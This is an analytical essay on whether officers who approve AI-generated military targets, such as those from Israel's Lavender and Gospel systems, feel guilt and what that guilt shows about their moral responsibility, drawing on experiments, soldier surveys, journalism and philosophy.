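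The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees chose correctly. Trainees made the right decision in 77.6 percent of cases with clear video and 69.4 percent with blurred video, but the second group was small. In one set of blurred clips, the researchers estimated an 87 percent chance of a correct decision with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, and even this gap was not significant. A wrong label should not help, so the gap may well be noise, but an experiment that can't detect a difference this large could also miss a real effect.

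The trainees often made mistakes that would have killed someone. With clear video and a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when a man in military dress held a rifle, but 32 percent when he held an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, trainees would shoot the man with the camera about two times in three. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

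Most trainees were still confident that they had decided correctly, including when they were wrong, so they had no reason to feel guilty. The same is true of approvers who never hear of a mistaken strike.

The researchers did not measure responsibility or guilt. Many trainees commented that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, and many stressed that a human must keep control of such decisions. But the trainees could compare each label with what they saw. An approver who has only a name and a score can distrust the software just as much and still have nothing better to rely on.

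Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also discuss a version of the shielding theory that they call moral buffering, in which an operator who defers to a machine can feel that he shares the responsibility with others in the organisation, including the people who introduced the machine. *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, also from the Australian Army's research centre, describes a fear much like Scharre's, that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. The experiments tested neither idea. The researchers recommend raising the stakes for future participants in order to study guilt, shame and the shifting of blame.

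### From the moment of choice to later guilt

The Belgian ratings give the shielding theory some support, since people who had a machine's advice said they were less responsible. But they also fit Galliott's argument that losing control can injure people. A cadet who marks 59 instead of 84 may be relieved that the decision was not all his, or may resent having had so little say in it. A relieved cadet and a resentful one could give the same responsibility rating, though they would probably feel very differently about a wrongful death.

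The ratings also record how people feel within seconds or minutes of acting, so they would miss any distress that distance delays but does not prevent. A weak sense of agency at the time would not necessarily protect an approver who learned of a mistake months later. He might feel worse because he remembers feeling nothing, much as the British sensor operator Jake hated that he seemed able to live with killing. Or he might still feel no guilt, for reasons a laboratory cannot reproduce.

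Caspar's participants actually hurt someone, but only briefly, and the victim had volunteered. Nobody was hurt in Salatino's or the Australian experiments. The number of decisions is a smaller problem, since each participant in the time-pressure experiment faced 180 trials, about as many as an officer who approves thirty names a day would reach in six days. But those decisions were simulated, and participants could leave them behind when they went home. The officer's decisions concern real people, and their number keeps growing.

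An experiment could get closer to the approver's situation without harming anyone. Participants could approve a long list of simulated targets, and only some would have time to check them. Weeks later, they would learn that one of their approvals had been wrong, and researchers could ask about guilt, shame and anger at the people who designed the procedure. Less guilt among those who had no time to check would favour the shielding theory, and more guilt would favour Galliott's.

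## What people who approved targets in recent wars have reported

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures moral injury among the people who approved targets in Gaza and Iran. Recent work argues by analogy or measures something else. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of crisis technologies such as robot swarms, argues that distance and reduced control do not reliably protect operators from psychological harm, but it relies on studies of drone operators. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, a post on his security blog, quotes a study that examined how far people trusted AI advice on targeting, not whether they felt guilty about following it.

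The closest evidence comes from surveys of Israeli combat soldiers, one psychologist's account of soldiers he met in military intelligence, and statements that approvers and their colleagues made to journalists.

### Surveys of Israeli soldiers

The psychologists Yossi Levi-Belz of the University of Haifa and Gadi Zerach of Ariel University have studied moral injury among Israeli soldiers since 2017. Based on their work, *The Heavy Mental Toll* (Rivlin, 2026), an article for the Israeli investigative site Shomrim, reports that one in two fighters in the war that followed October 7 is at risk of moral injury.

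Before the war, the two researchers found that 20 to 35 percent of Israeli soldiers reported exposure to at least one potentially morally injurious event during their service, a rate similar to that in other armies. Levi-Belz estimates that 40 to 50 percent, especially reservists, were exposed to such events during the war. He told Rivlin that he had no confirmed data yet and was relying on various samples and clinical experience.

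Most people who experience such an event don't develop moral injury. Rivlin reports that studies in other countries put the share who do at 6 percent, which would mean that about 3 percent of Israeli soldiers were injured. However, the 6 percent may be a share of everyone surveyed, not only of those exposed. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* covers 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders, of whom 6.0 percent screened positive for probable moral injury. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* describes a survey of the same size and the same occupations, in which 47.3 percent reported exposure. If these are the same people, and everyone who screened positive had been exposed, about 13 percent of the exposed were injured. The Israeli share would then be 5 or 6 percent. American nurses and firefighters are a poor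 guide to soldiers in Gaza, so the calculation mainly shows that far fewer people may be injured than are at risk.

Even a rate of a few percent would matter, because people who screened positive in the American survey had more than three times the odds of current suicidal thoughts, after the researchers adjusted for other mental health problems.

The Israeli samples consist mostly of people who fought. For example, *Moral Injury and Suicide Ideation Among Combat Veterans* (Levi-Belz, Zerach and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 336 combat veterans who volunteered for the study. Those who reported more wrongdoing of their own also reported more suicidal thoughts, and shame statistically accounted for at least part of the link. They answered only once, so the shame might have come from the suicidal thoughts or from something else. *Longitudinal associations between potentially morally injurious events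 and posttraumatic stress* (Levinstein, Levi-Belz and colleagues) followed combat veterans over time to address this kind of problem. Rivlin mentions studies of combatants and of medical teams during the coronavirus pandemic, but none of intelligence staff, and Levi-Belz did not give a separate wartime estimate for them. The surveys therefore provide no rate of moral injury among approvers, although the finding about shame could apply to an approver who believes he did wrong.

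The results on betrayal are even harder to apply to soldiers who approve targets. A month after the October 7 attack, 48 percent of a representative sample of Israelis said they felt betrayed by their leaders and commanders. *The lingering wounds of betrayal* (2025) followed 600 Israeli adults to see whether this feeling contributed to their distress a year later. But in August 2023, before the war, Levi-Belz surveyed 5,000 people protesting the government's plans for the courts, and at least 73 percent reported a betrayal of this kind. An Israeli intelligence officer who says his leaders betrayed him might be thinking of the courts, the failure to prevent the attack, or the hostages, so researchers surveying approvers would have to ask which one they meant.

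### Soldiers who marked houses

Levi-Belz also served about 300 days of reserve duty as a clinical psychologist in the Intelligence Corps, and has met hundreds of soldiers in the field, in therapy and on retreats. Some in the Intelligence Corps told him they had put X's on houses where 2,000 to 3,000 Palestinians were killed in the first month of the war, and it had seemed justified. In another interview, he said some who had marked houses came to him later, when they had begun to see themselves as responsible for thousands of deaths.

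This is the closest thing to a clinical report on approvers. It suggests that people can feel responsible for deaths they caused only by marking a building, and that the number of deaths alone can trouble them, even if they know nothing about any individual victim.

Levi-Belz does not say whether software proposed the houses, though the Gospel was built to propose buildings. He also doesn't say how many soldiers were troubled, or compare them with colleagues who did the same work and felt fine. He has studied moral injury for about ten years, so he can probably recognise it, but he may also be quicker than other psychologists to see it. His account is more credible because he was serving in the Intelligence Corps and didn't meet only soldiers who had come to a clinic for help.

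He also told Rivlin that the injury often comes late, sometimes a week or two after a soldier takes off the uniform and sometimes years later. He said he has met many people for whom it came when they held their first child. Ynet's *Haunted by guilt and betrayal*, a shorter version of the same article, also includes this point. If he is right, approvers who seemed untroubled in the winter of 2023 may not have felt the injury yet.

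Levi-Belz's favourite example is the film director Ari Folman. As a soldier in Lebanon in 1982, Folman fired flares that lit up the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps while a Christian militia massacred Palestinians there. He killed nobody and was in no danger, and for twenty years he did not remember it. Levi-Belz thinks Folman judged, by his own moral code, that he had cooperated with a massacre. Folman's part was smaller than an approver's in one way, because the militia did not need his agreement. We know about his guilt from a film he made about himself, which doesn't show how common such guilt was among the other soldiers who fired flares that night.

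Other clinicians mostly talk about soldiers on the ground. Tamar Lavi, a trauma psychologist, described patients tormented by harming civilians, or by entering a house and suddenly seeing a child's bedroom. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, cites Ronen Sidi, a clinical psychologist at an Israeli hospital, on moral injury over the deaths of innocent people. It also reports official figures that 22,300 Israeli troops were in treatment for war injuries, 60 percent of them with post-traumatic stress. These figures can't show how many have moral injury. According to Rivlin, the Israeli army avoids the term altogether and prefers "identity injury".

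### What Lavender's users said in 2024

B. told +972 Magazine, as quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He might have meant that the deaths were not really his doing, since the result would have been the same without him, or that he should have added something and did not. The shielding theory predicts the first attitude, and Galliott's theory predicts the second.

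Another remark supports the shielding theory more clearly. An officer who had used Lavender told the Guardian that everyone there, including him, had lost people on October 7, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. He said this after months of real decisions, whereas the Belgian cadets had faced only simulated ones. But he was comparing the machine with grieving soldiers, whom he trusted less. Levi-Belz thinks that fighting out of a desire for revenge leads to moral injury once the anger fades. Perhaps an officer who let the machine choose targets acted less out of revenge and so will have less to regret. Or perhaps the machine made it easier for angry people to approve more targets, and their regret will be worse.

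The same group included an officer who accepted the software's errors as part of fighting a war. At the other extreme, a former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Condemning a system is different from feeling guilty. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the officers describe loose rules, hasty checks and known errors, but none of them says he is ashamed of a name he approved. They may still have been ashamed, since a troubled conscience is one reason to risk describing secret work to a reporter. They also spoke only about six months into the war, and by Levi-Belz's account much of the regret takes longer to show.

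### Guilt about the machine and guilt about the permitted deaths

In October 2026, four former intelligence and targeting soldiers described their work to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. A Turkish outlet's summary, *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (News, 2026), includes their account of the October 31, 2023 strike on the Jabalia refugee camp, which targeted Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. A soldier whom Haaretz calls D said they knew Biari was in a tunnel but not which building he was under, so they chose to destroy all the inhabited buildings above the tunnel. Nobody warned the residents, because a warning might have let him escape.

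A second soldier, called A, said that intelligence estimated 250 to 300 civilians would likely die, so the decision went to the chief of staff. The soldiers later learned that about 250 people had died. A remembers being shocked that the army killed hundreds to reach a man who would not have counted as a target a few weeks earlier.

By A's account, the strike went roughly as planned. American drone crews reacted worst when a strike went wrong, but A was shocked by one that killed the number of people he had been told to expect. An approver might therefore be troubled by correct decisions as well as mistaken ones. The army disputes this account. It says that it replanned the strike several times to reduce the harm, that it did not expect hundreds of civilian casualties, and that the damage exceeded its assessment. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, which relays the same testimony, adds that the army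 had calculated about 100 people killed or wounded. If the army is right, A was reacting to a strike that went wrong.

Nobody in these summaries suggests that a machine picked out Biari, and A also described people marking targets carelessly without software. He said the Targeting Directorate took in reservists who had never served in intelligence, and that they looked for the most insignificant targets, marking anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. American crews who felt unprepared to kill were more likely to react badly afterwards, so these reservists may be more at risk than career intelligence officers.

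One way to tell kinds of guilt apart is to ask what would have to change for the guilt to go away. If an officer approved a strike on a civilian after checking only that the voice was male, better software or a longer check would have prevented the mistake. If he approved a strike on a real militant that also killed 15 neighbours, as the rules allowed, perfect software would not have helped, because killing the neighbours was part of the decision. The soldiers who told Levi-Belz about thousands of deaths seem closer to the second case, and so does A. B.'s description of the 20-second check puts him closer to the first, if he feels guilty at all.

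The two problems are connected, though. People familiar with the army's practices told The Washington Post that the army had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some argued that automation had made this possible by producing so many low-level targets. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per junior suspect permits 150 deaths if analysts find ten suspects, and 15,000 if software finds a thousand. An approver who feels guilty about the total may therefore be reacting to both the limit and the software, and might not be able to say how much of his guilt comes from each.

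### Anger at the army

Anger at commanders is clearest in people who witnessed an incident themselves. Contropiano's *Confessioni di un operatore di droni dell'esercito israeliano* (2026), an Italian version of another Haaretz interview, describes a reserve major and drone operator under the pseudonym Nir. On March 23, 2025, he watched on his screens as Israeli soldiers in Rafah ambushed a convoy of ambulances and shot medical workers who were begging for their lives. The soldiers reported 15 Hamas militants, then 12, and finally three suspects. The army called it a mistaken identification, and its chief lawyer has since ordered a criminal investigation.

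Nir said he was broken partly by the shooting, but also by what the troops did afterwards and the sense that a whole system could carry on as though nothing had happened. This is close to Shay's idea of betrayal. But Nir also feels guilty about his own strikes. He had thought distance from his targets would protect him, but over time it made the guilt worse. He said the person in the chair is not God but does decide whether to attack. He took drugs, had anxiety attacks and psychosis, and attacked his partner in his sleep. He went on serving for more than a year after the ambush.

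Nir's case fits the theory that distance only delays the injury. But it is weak evidence about soldiers who approve names on a list, because he saw children, parents and families on his screens for years, and much of his trauma dates from before this war.

Maya, a personnel officer in a reserve tank battalion, was further from the decision. TRT World's *Pangs of guilt*, a summary of a Haaretz article from April 2026, describes her sitting in a command room when five unarmed Palestinians crossed a line the army had set. The commander ordered a tank to fire, and four of the five died. Soldiers caged the survivor and urinated on him while Maya laughed with the others. An investigator later established that he was innocent and had only been trying to go home. Maya felt dirty and began to shower compulsively. She asked what it said about her that she had stood there and done nothing.

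She had not approved the shooting, but she still seems haunted by the prisoner's helplessness and her own laughter. Her story shows that someone in a command room can feel lasting shame without having given an order. She may feel more shame about the one person she saw humiliated than about the four who died.

Haaretz interviewed pilots, drone operators and officers in the army's underground headquarters in April 2025, in an article reproduced by the Greek news site Zougla. Some described suddenly seeing the faces of people they had killed and trying to shut them out. Some wondered whether to go on serving, while others thought the strikes were regrettable but valid. Many of these officers had just argued over an open letter from air force personnel, which called for a deal to free the hostages even if it ended the war. Some refused to sign because the letter briefly mentioned innocent civilians,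 while others thought the mention was too mild.

### Refusals

In *It's time for Israelis to talk about the mass killings of Palestinians*, the Israeli political scientist Bar-Joseph (2026) estimates that at least hundreds of people in intelligence, operations and air crews took part in strikes that killed or injured tens of thousands of civilians. As far as is known, he writes, none of them refused an order. He contrasts this with the 1982 war in Lebanon, when worries about civilian deaths affected aircrews' willingness to attack. The air force commander, David Ivry, told crews who feared heavy civilian casualties to contact him so that he could decide himself.

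Bar-Joseph can count only the refusals that became public. His account would not include a reservist who stopped reporting for duty or asked for a different desk, or an approver who quietly rejected a name, much as some of Campo's drone crew members hid their refusals. The lack of open refusals therefore suggests that few approvers felt enough guilt to risk a confrontation, but it doesn't show that they felt none.

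### American targeting staff and the school in Minab

American targeting staff may face similar problems, but most of what journalists have published about them is prediction. In The New York Times' *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say* (2025), experts warned that American strikes on boats in the Caribbean could psychologically harm everyone involved, from the analysts who gather intelligence and the targeters who call for a strike to the staff who watch the video in operations centres. They were worried about killings that troops might think illegal or appalling. The same danger would exist even if people had found every boat without software.

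The staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab have a more specific reason for guilt, since they know whom they helped to kill. Angelus News, a Catholic outlet, reported in March 2026 that 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to the defense secretary asking what part AI had played in choosing targets and at what point a human had checked its work. The article does not report how those staff feel about the strike.

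Their feelings may depend on how they think the mistake happened, and AI's role is still in dispute. A targeting officer who believes software put the school on the list might feel, as Galliott predicts, that he lent his name to a decision he could not control. If he believes the database was out of date, he might be angry with the people who maintained it, or blame himself for not looking at a recent picture. He might also blame the leaders who made the staff cuts. When the Pentagon publishes its findings, some approvers could learn that they have been blaming the wrong thing. Commanders' insistence that humans always make the final decision could also add to an approver's guilt, because it would mean that a human decided to hit the school.

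### Who speaks

The soldiers in these accounts chose to talk, and journalists chose to quote them. Suppose that 15 of the 300 soldiers in a target centre have moral injury and are ten times as likely as the others to speak to a reporter. About a third of those who spoke would then have moral injury, although the rate in the centre was 5 percent. Several of the Haaretz interviews also reached foreign readers through Turkish or left-wing outlets that strongly oppose the war and have good reason to pick out the most damning passages.

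Memory can distort the accounts too. A described his shock three years after the Jabalia strike, when many more Israelis were questioning the war than in October 2023. He may have felt it at the time, or he may only remember it that way now.

Other pressures discourage people from speaking. The most ashamed may avoid both reporters and therapists. Intelligence staff have secrets to keep, so some may not feel free to tell a civilian psychologist what they did. Some people are also hostile to the whole subject. At some of Levi-Belz and Zerach's lectures, audience members stood up and shouted that the two were calling Israeli soldiers immoral. An approver who expected that reaction from his friends or his unit would have a good reason to say nothing.

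## Whether guilt shows that an approver is responsible

Some of the intelligence soldiers who talked to Levi-Belz had come to believe they were responsible for thousands of deaths. They may have been right, but their distress does not prove it. Armies say that a person always decides on a machine-generated target, but critics say that a person who spends seconds on a name decides almost nothing. An approver's guilt seems to support the armies' claim, since people seldom feel guilty about events they had no part in.

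The argument from guilt to responsibility has four steps:

1. An approver feels guilty about a strike.
2. To feel guilty is to see oneself as having done wrong.
3. So the approver did wrong.
4. People can do wrong only in matters for which they have some responsibility, so responsibility stayed with the approver and did not pass to the software.

The conclusion may be true of many approvers, but every step is open to doubt.

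An approver's distress may not be guilt. The philosopher Nancy Sherman (2014) writes in *Recovering Lost Goodness* that many soldiers she has spoken with don't easily use the word, and that one talked about "fault" and "responsibility" instead. She also thinks guilt can hide shame. Guilt usually concerns something a person did to someone else, which he can try to make up for, while shame concerns falling short of the person he wanted to be. B. called himself a stamp of approval, and an officer ashamed of having become one might describe the feeling as guilt. His shame could be accurate even if he had wronged nobody in particular.

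### Guilt that does not fit the facts

Seeing oneself as a wrongdoer doesn't make one a wrongdoer. As *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* explains, an emotion is fitting when its object has the property that the emotion represents it as having, so it is fitting to fear a rattlesnake in the wild but not a toy snake. An approver's guilt is therefore fitting only if he did wrong. To use his guilt as evidence that he did, we would need to know that approvers' guilt is usually accurate, which would be hard to check because people disagree about which approvers did wrong.

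People often feel guilty for things that are not their fault, as when a soldier survives and a friend dies. Guilt can also persist after a person has concluded that he is not to blame. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant when it conflicts with the person's own judgement, as when someone fears a dog he believes to be harmless.

In *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, Patricia Greenspan (1992) argues that people can feel guilty without believing that they are. Her cases include a driver who kills a child in an unavoidable accident, survivors, and people who feel guilty about what their group did. She disagrees with John Rawls, who held that such feelings are not real guilt. Either view weakens the argument that an approver's guilt shows he is responsible. If Rawls is right, an approver who thinks he did nothing wrong isn't really feeling guilty.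 If Greenspan is right, he is, but his guilt does not even show that he believes he is guilty.

One of Sherman's cases is close to an approver's. In Iraq, Captain John Prior approved a replacement battery for an armoured vehicle on the advice of his engineers. It had the right voltage but a different amperage. When someone turned on the ignition, the current jumped to the turret and fired the gun, killing a private named Joseph Mayek. Prior told Sherman that he clearly wasn't "egregiously responsible", yet years later he still felt guilty for causing Mayek's death. Like an approver, he had signed off on a technical recommendation that other people carried out. But unlike an approver who knows the system's error rate, he had not been warned that the battery might fire the gun.

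The philosopher Michael Brady thinks that recalcitrant emotions waste people's attention on questions they have already answered. Sherman replies that in hard cases they often haven't. Her example is Tom Fiebrandt, a 21-year-old sergeant who led a team of intelligence analysts in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar. While he was on compulsory leave in Qatar, a roadside bomb killed his friend Lieutenant Edens and two others on a road that Fiebrandt knew to be dangerous. He was sure he would have advised against taking that road. He wondered whether he was like a homeowner who put off fencing his pool until a child drowned in it, or like an off-duty policeman who had useful information but was nowhere near the scene. It took him months to decide that he was more like the policeman.

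For Fiebrandt, then, guilt was a way of working out what he was responsible for. This suggests that an approver's guilt can be useful as a sign that he has an open question about his own conduct. But it doesn't show that he is responsible, since Fiebrandt felt guilty for months before largely clearing himself.

Some clinical descriptions go further and treat the guilt as mistaken from the start. Alexander puts "inappropriate guilt and shame" first in his list of the signs of moral injury. Devitt writes that moral injury makes people feel more responsible than is reasonable for their part in a complex targeting system. If inappropriate guilt is part of what moral injury means, a morally injured approver's guilt cannot show that he did wrong. But this would settle the question by definition, without examining what he did. Litz's definition, which many researchers use, does not require the guilt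 to be mistaken.

Disproportionate guilt can also be partly justified. An officer who blames himself entirely for a death that was one-tenth his fault overestimates his share of the blame, but he is right that he was at fault. Devitt's account is consistent with this, because she regards feeling responsible as the healthy middle ground between moral injury and not caring.

Even if a decent person would feel guilty in an approver's place, as some also argue, this doesn't show that the approver is responsible. Yao's *The good fit* describes D'Arms and Jacobson's warning against inferring that an emotion is accurate because feeling it would be morally appropriate, a mistake they call the moralistic fallacy. We may admire Prior for his guilt and still think that the accident was not his fault.

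### Causing a death, answering for it and being to blame

An approver may have caused a death, be answerable for it, or be to blame for it, and one of these may hold without the others. The argument instead treats responsibility as a single thing that either stays with him or passes to the software. He caused the death if his act contributed to it. He is answerable if other people can fairly expect him to explain his part and to show concern for those he harmed. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* points out that after a genuine accident, showing concern often matters more than admitting wrongdoing.

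Devitt, following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, says that a person is to blame for a harm if his action was faulty and was at least a significant cause of it. He must have known the situation he was in, been able to act differently, and had real control over the decision. Someone who was misinformed by others is not to blame unless he kept himself from finding out the truth. An action can be faulty even if the person did not intend harm. It is reckless if he can foresee the harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if he does not consider harm that was probable.

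Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, distinguishes the driver's agent-regret from ordinary regret and remorse. Ordinary regret is the wish that things had gone otherwise, and a stranger who reads about the accident can feel it. Only the person who did the harm can properly feel remorse or agent-regret, but only remorse includes the belief that he was at fault. The driver still wants to apologise and make amends himself, and a payment from an insurance fund would not be enough for him.

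Perhaps what approvers call guilt is often agent-regret, the regret people feel at having caused harm even when they were not at fault. If so, the feeling shows only that they know they contributed to a death, and an approver could feel it even about a strike he had checked for five hours.

It is not obvious why the driver should feel anything that a well-informed bystander does not. Part of Sussman's explanation is that people judge themselves leniently, so the driver can't be sure he was blameless, and withholding an apology he owed would be worse than offering one he didn't owe. This reasoning applies strongly to an approver, who has more reason than the driver to suspect that he was at fault.

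Sussman defends agent-regret mainly by arguing that bad luck made the driver and the child enemies. The child, or someone watching, would have had the right to stop the truck by force, even if this injured an innocent driver. Once the accident is over, the driver and the parents need to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies. No ritual exists for this, so the driver borrows the one for wrongdoing and asks for forgiveness.

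A civil defence worker whom Lavender marked by mistake was in the child's position, since he would have had the right to defend himself against the strike, whatever the approver believed. But an approver who never learns which men the software marked by mistake cannot face their families. He may also find it harder to recover. On Williams's view, the driver should start from agent-regret and work through it, and his friends can help by showing him that the accident couldn't have been his fault. An officer's friends cannot honestly tell him that if he checked only that a voice was male.

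An approver's certainty that he deserves to feel guilty adds little evidence that he is responsible. Helmreich (2025) observes in *Guilt Without Fault* that many people who know they blamelessly harmed others still experience their guilt as fitting and think they shouldn't try to overcome it.

### Small parts in large killings

An approver can also say that he made no difference, because a colleague at the next desk would have approved the same names. Christopher Kutz (2010) rejects this kind of excuse in *Complicitous Accountability*. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen. The city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, but Kutz holds each of them accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

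A person can cause a death that would have happened anyway, though. A bomb that lands on a burning street may kill people whom the fire would have killed a few minutes later, and the man who dropped it still killed them. Likewise, this officer approved the name, even though a colleague might have done so otherwise. Kutz's principle is therefore more useful for the rest of the campaign, including strikes on names that other officers approved.

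On Kutz's view, someone who intentionally takes part in a bombing campaign is accountable for the harm the whole campaign does, as well as for his own share of it. If he is right, the soldiers who felt responsible for thousands of deaths may have been closer to the truth than an officer who counts only the names on his own list. Being accountable in this sense is not the same as being guilty of murder. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a short essay that applies Kutz's ideas to civilian deaths in war, holds that the people involved in a killing owe an account of it and ought to feel something like deep regret, but don't necessarily deserve severe punishment.

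Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle by arguing that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are to blame for it, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it. This seems too broad for a modern army. A technician who keeps the target centre's computers running also knows what they are for, but it would be odd to blame him as much as the officer who approves the names. The essay on Kutz suggests a way to separate them, since it describes complicity as an addition to whatever a person owes for the harm he directly caused. The technician is mainly responsible through complicity, while the approver also has to answer for the particular names he approved.

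If Kutz is right, approvers remain responsible because they intentionally took part. Their guilt might be the right response to that, but it does not show that they are responsible. We would learn whether they intentionally took part by asking what they did and why.

### Two hundred names

Suppose an officer approves 200 names, spending 20 seconds on each as B. described, or about 67 minutes in total. If Lavender's error rate was about 10 percent, as the army's sample suggested, about 20 of the men were not really affiliated with Hamas. The officer knows the rate but never learns which men were misidentified.

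The software had a 90% chance of being right about any one name, so if he picked a man from the list and felt guilty about having marked a civilian, he would probably be mistaken. But he almost certainly approved some men by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 names are correct is less than one in a billion. His guilt is therefore accurate only if it is about the wrongly approved men as a group, since he can't identify them individually.

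Suppose two officers know the same things and make the same checks, but by chance one approves a list with 14 wrong names and the other a list with 26. Neither ever learns the number, so it can't affect how guilty he feels. It also shouldn't affect how much we blame him. An officer's guilt could therefore match his fault even though it doesn't reflect how many mistakes he approved, if it depends on what he knew and could have done.

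Guilt can sometimes show how responsible an approver is. If a commander told an officer that the software was right 99 times out of 100, and the officer had no reason to doubt it, he would expect two errors in 200 names. He would probably feel less guilty than a colleague who knew the real error rate, and he would also be less to blame, even though both lists contained about 20 wrong names. But a third officer might suspect that the error rate was high and deliberately not ask. He could feel as comfortable as the officer whom the commander misled, yet on Devitt's account he could be to blame, because he kept himself uninformed.

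It is harder to settle what the officer could have done. Ten minutes on each name would have taken more than 33 hours. If we assume, for illustration, that a check of that length would have caught half of the 20 errors, then the short check let through ten men whom the longer one would have saved. An officer who feels equally guilty about all 20 is blaming himself for ten mistakes that no available check would have caught.

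Even for the ten men a longer check would have saved, his fault depends on whether anyone would have given him the 33 hours. If he was free to take them, he resembles Fiebrandt's homeowner, who knew that an unfenced pool was dangerous without knowing which child might fall in. If his commanders would have refused, his only real choice was whether to keep approving names at all. Rejecting names at random would hardly have helped, since he would have had to reject about 20 to save two wrongly marked men.

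An officer who knows the error rate is closer to reckless than negligent by Devitt's definitions, because he has considered the harm and can foresee it. Whether he did nothing to prevent it depends on whether he could have looked longer at each target, complained or asked for other work, and on what consequences he would have faced for each.

| Sense of responsibility | Captain Prior | Officer with 200 names |
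|---|---|---|
| Causing the death | Yes, he approved the battery that set off the gun | Yes, for any strike that needed his agreement, although others chose the name and dropped the bomb |
| Answerable for it | Yes, to Mayek's family and the unit | Yes, but he doesn't know which families |
| To blame for it | Probably not, because nobody foresaw the fault | To some degree, if he knew the error rate and could have looked longer or refused |

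The table covers only the wrongly marked men. The officer may also feel guilty about families who died beside the 180 men whom the software marked correctly. Whether that guilt is fitting depends on whether the army was wrong to permit as many civilian deaths as it did, and on how much he knew about the permitted number when he approved the names.

### Whether the guilt counts against a responsibility gap

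The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He argued that nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do, so its makers and users may lack the control needed to hold them responsible fairly. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He concluded that it would be unfair to hold the programmers, the commander who sends the weapon out or the weapon itself responsible for a war crime that the weapon committed. He objected to using such weapons because he thought a war can't be fought justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths.

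Both men were writing about machines that act without a person approving each action. Requiring approval looks like a way to close the responsibility gap, but an approver's guilt doesn't prove that it has worked. The lorry driver feels terrible and is not to blame, so approvers could feel terrible even if nobody is to blame.

The facts behind the guilt are better evidence against a responsibility gap than the guilt itself. Nobody could predict which names Lavender would get wrong, but the army had estimated how many. The people who decided to use the lists despite that error rate, and to shorten the checks, could foresee roughly what would follow. Any gap is therefore limited to individual deaths. Perhaps nobody is fairly to blame for the death of a particular civil defence worker, while several people are to blame for a procedure that was bound to kill men like him.

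*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that any accountability gap that arises with AI comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices and isn't inherent in the technology. It warns that AI can become a "moral car wash" for leaders, who come to experience violence as technically authorised instead of as their own. It compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire based on an unverified report. Its model of responsibility is the US Navy's practice of relieving a ship's captain of command after a negligent collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin.

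This rule shows that an institution can decide in advance who will answer for a failure, but not that the captain did anything wrong that night. It also fits commanders better than approvers, because a captain trains her crew, while an intelligence officer with a list did not choose the software or the length of the check. An army could formally close the responsibility gap by declaring that whoever signs is responsible, but that might turn its most junior people into moral crumple zones. If an approver then felt guilty because his commanders kept telling him that the decision was his, his guilt would be poor evidence that it was.

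A gap may be more likely where each person knows only part of what matters. If the officials' account of the Minab strike is right, the people who approved it may not have known about changes an analyst had recorded in an unconnected system. The analyst may have had no way of knowing that anyone was planning a strike. Each could feel guilty, much as Fiebrandt did, and each might have a reasonable excuse. The people who left the two systems unconnected may have a weaker excuse, but they could feel no guilt because they never think of themselves as part of the strike.

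### What guilt can be evidence of

An approver's guilt alone shows little about his responsibility, but what he feels guilty about can be more useful. An officer may say that he knew one name in ten was wrong, or that he could have listened to the whole recording. What he knew and what he could have done bear directly on blame, and investigators can check both statements. The statements would be just as useful if he made them calmly, but guilt may be what leads him to make them.

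Such statements are not always reliable. After Edens's death, Fiebrandt kept imagining that he had known about the mission in advance, although nobody had told him. Sherman says Fiebrandt blamed himself for not knowing something he couldn't easily have known at the time. An approver who reads about Lavender's error rate two years later may likewise come to believe that he always knew. Guilt he felt before the news came out is therefore better evidence of what he knew. An officer who told a friend in the first week that the checks were too short must already have had doubts.

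Software may help determine whether an approver is responsible, because it can record what he saw and how long he looked. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* notes that such an audit trail provides evidence for holding people to account but doesn't make anyone accountable by itself. An approver could feel the same guilt whether the log showed that he never opened the file that would have revealed a mistake or that the file contained no sign of one.

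An approver's guilt may also be evidence about other people's responsibility. An officer who regrets spending only 20 seconds checking each target will probably explain who told him that was enough.

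## What the absence of guilt shows

An approver's lack of guilt does not settle whether he is responsible for a death. He may feel nothing because the decision was never really his and responsibility passed to the software or to nobody, which would support the critics who think he decides almost nothing. But people can feel nothing about a death for several other reasons, most of which leave an approver as responsible as he was before.

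| Why he feels no guilt | What follows for his responsibility | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| He believes the strike was right | He is responsible for it, whether or not he is correct | He can say why he chose to approve it and what would have made him refuse |
| He never learned what happened | He still helped cause the death, and may be to blame | He becomes troubled when someone tells him |
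| He feels that the machine or the procedure decided | Nothing, because the feeling may be mistaken | He feels more responsible for targets he found himself |
| He has disengaged morally | He is as responsible as before, but no longer feels it | He relies on excuses that he would not accept from an enemy |
| The guilt has not come yet | The same as if he felt it now | He reports guilt when researchers ask again years later |
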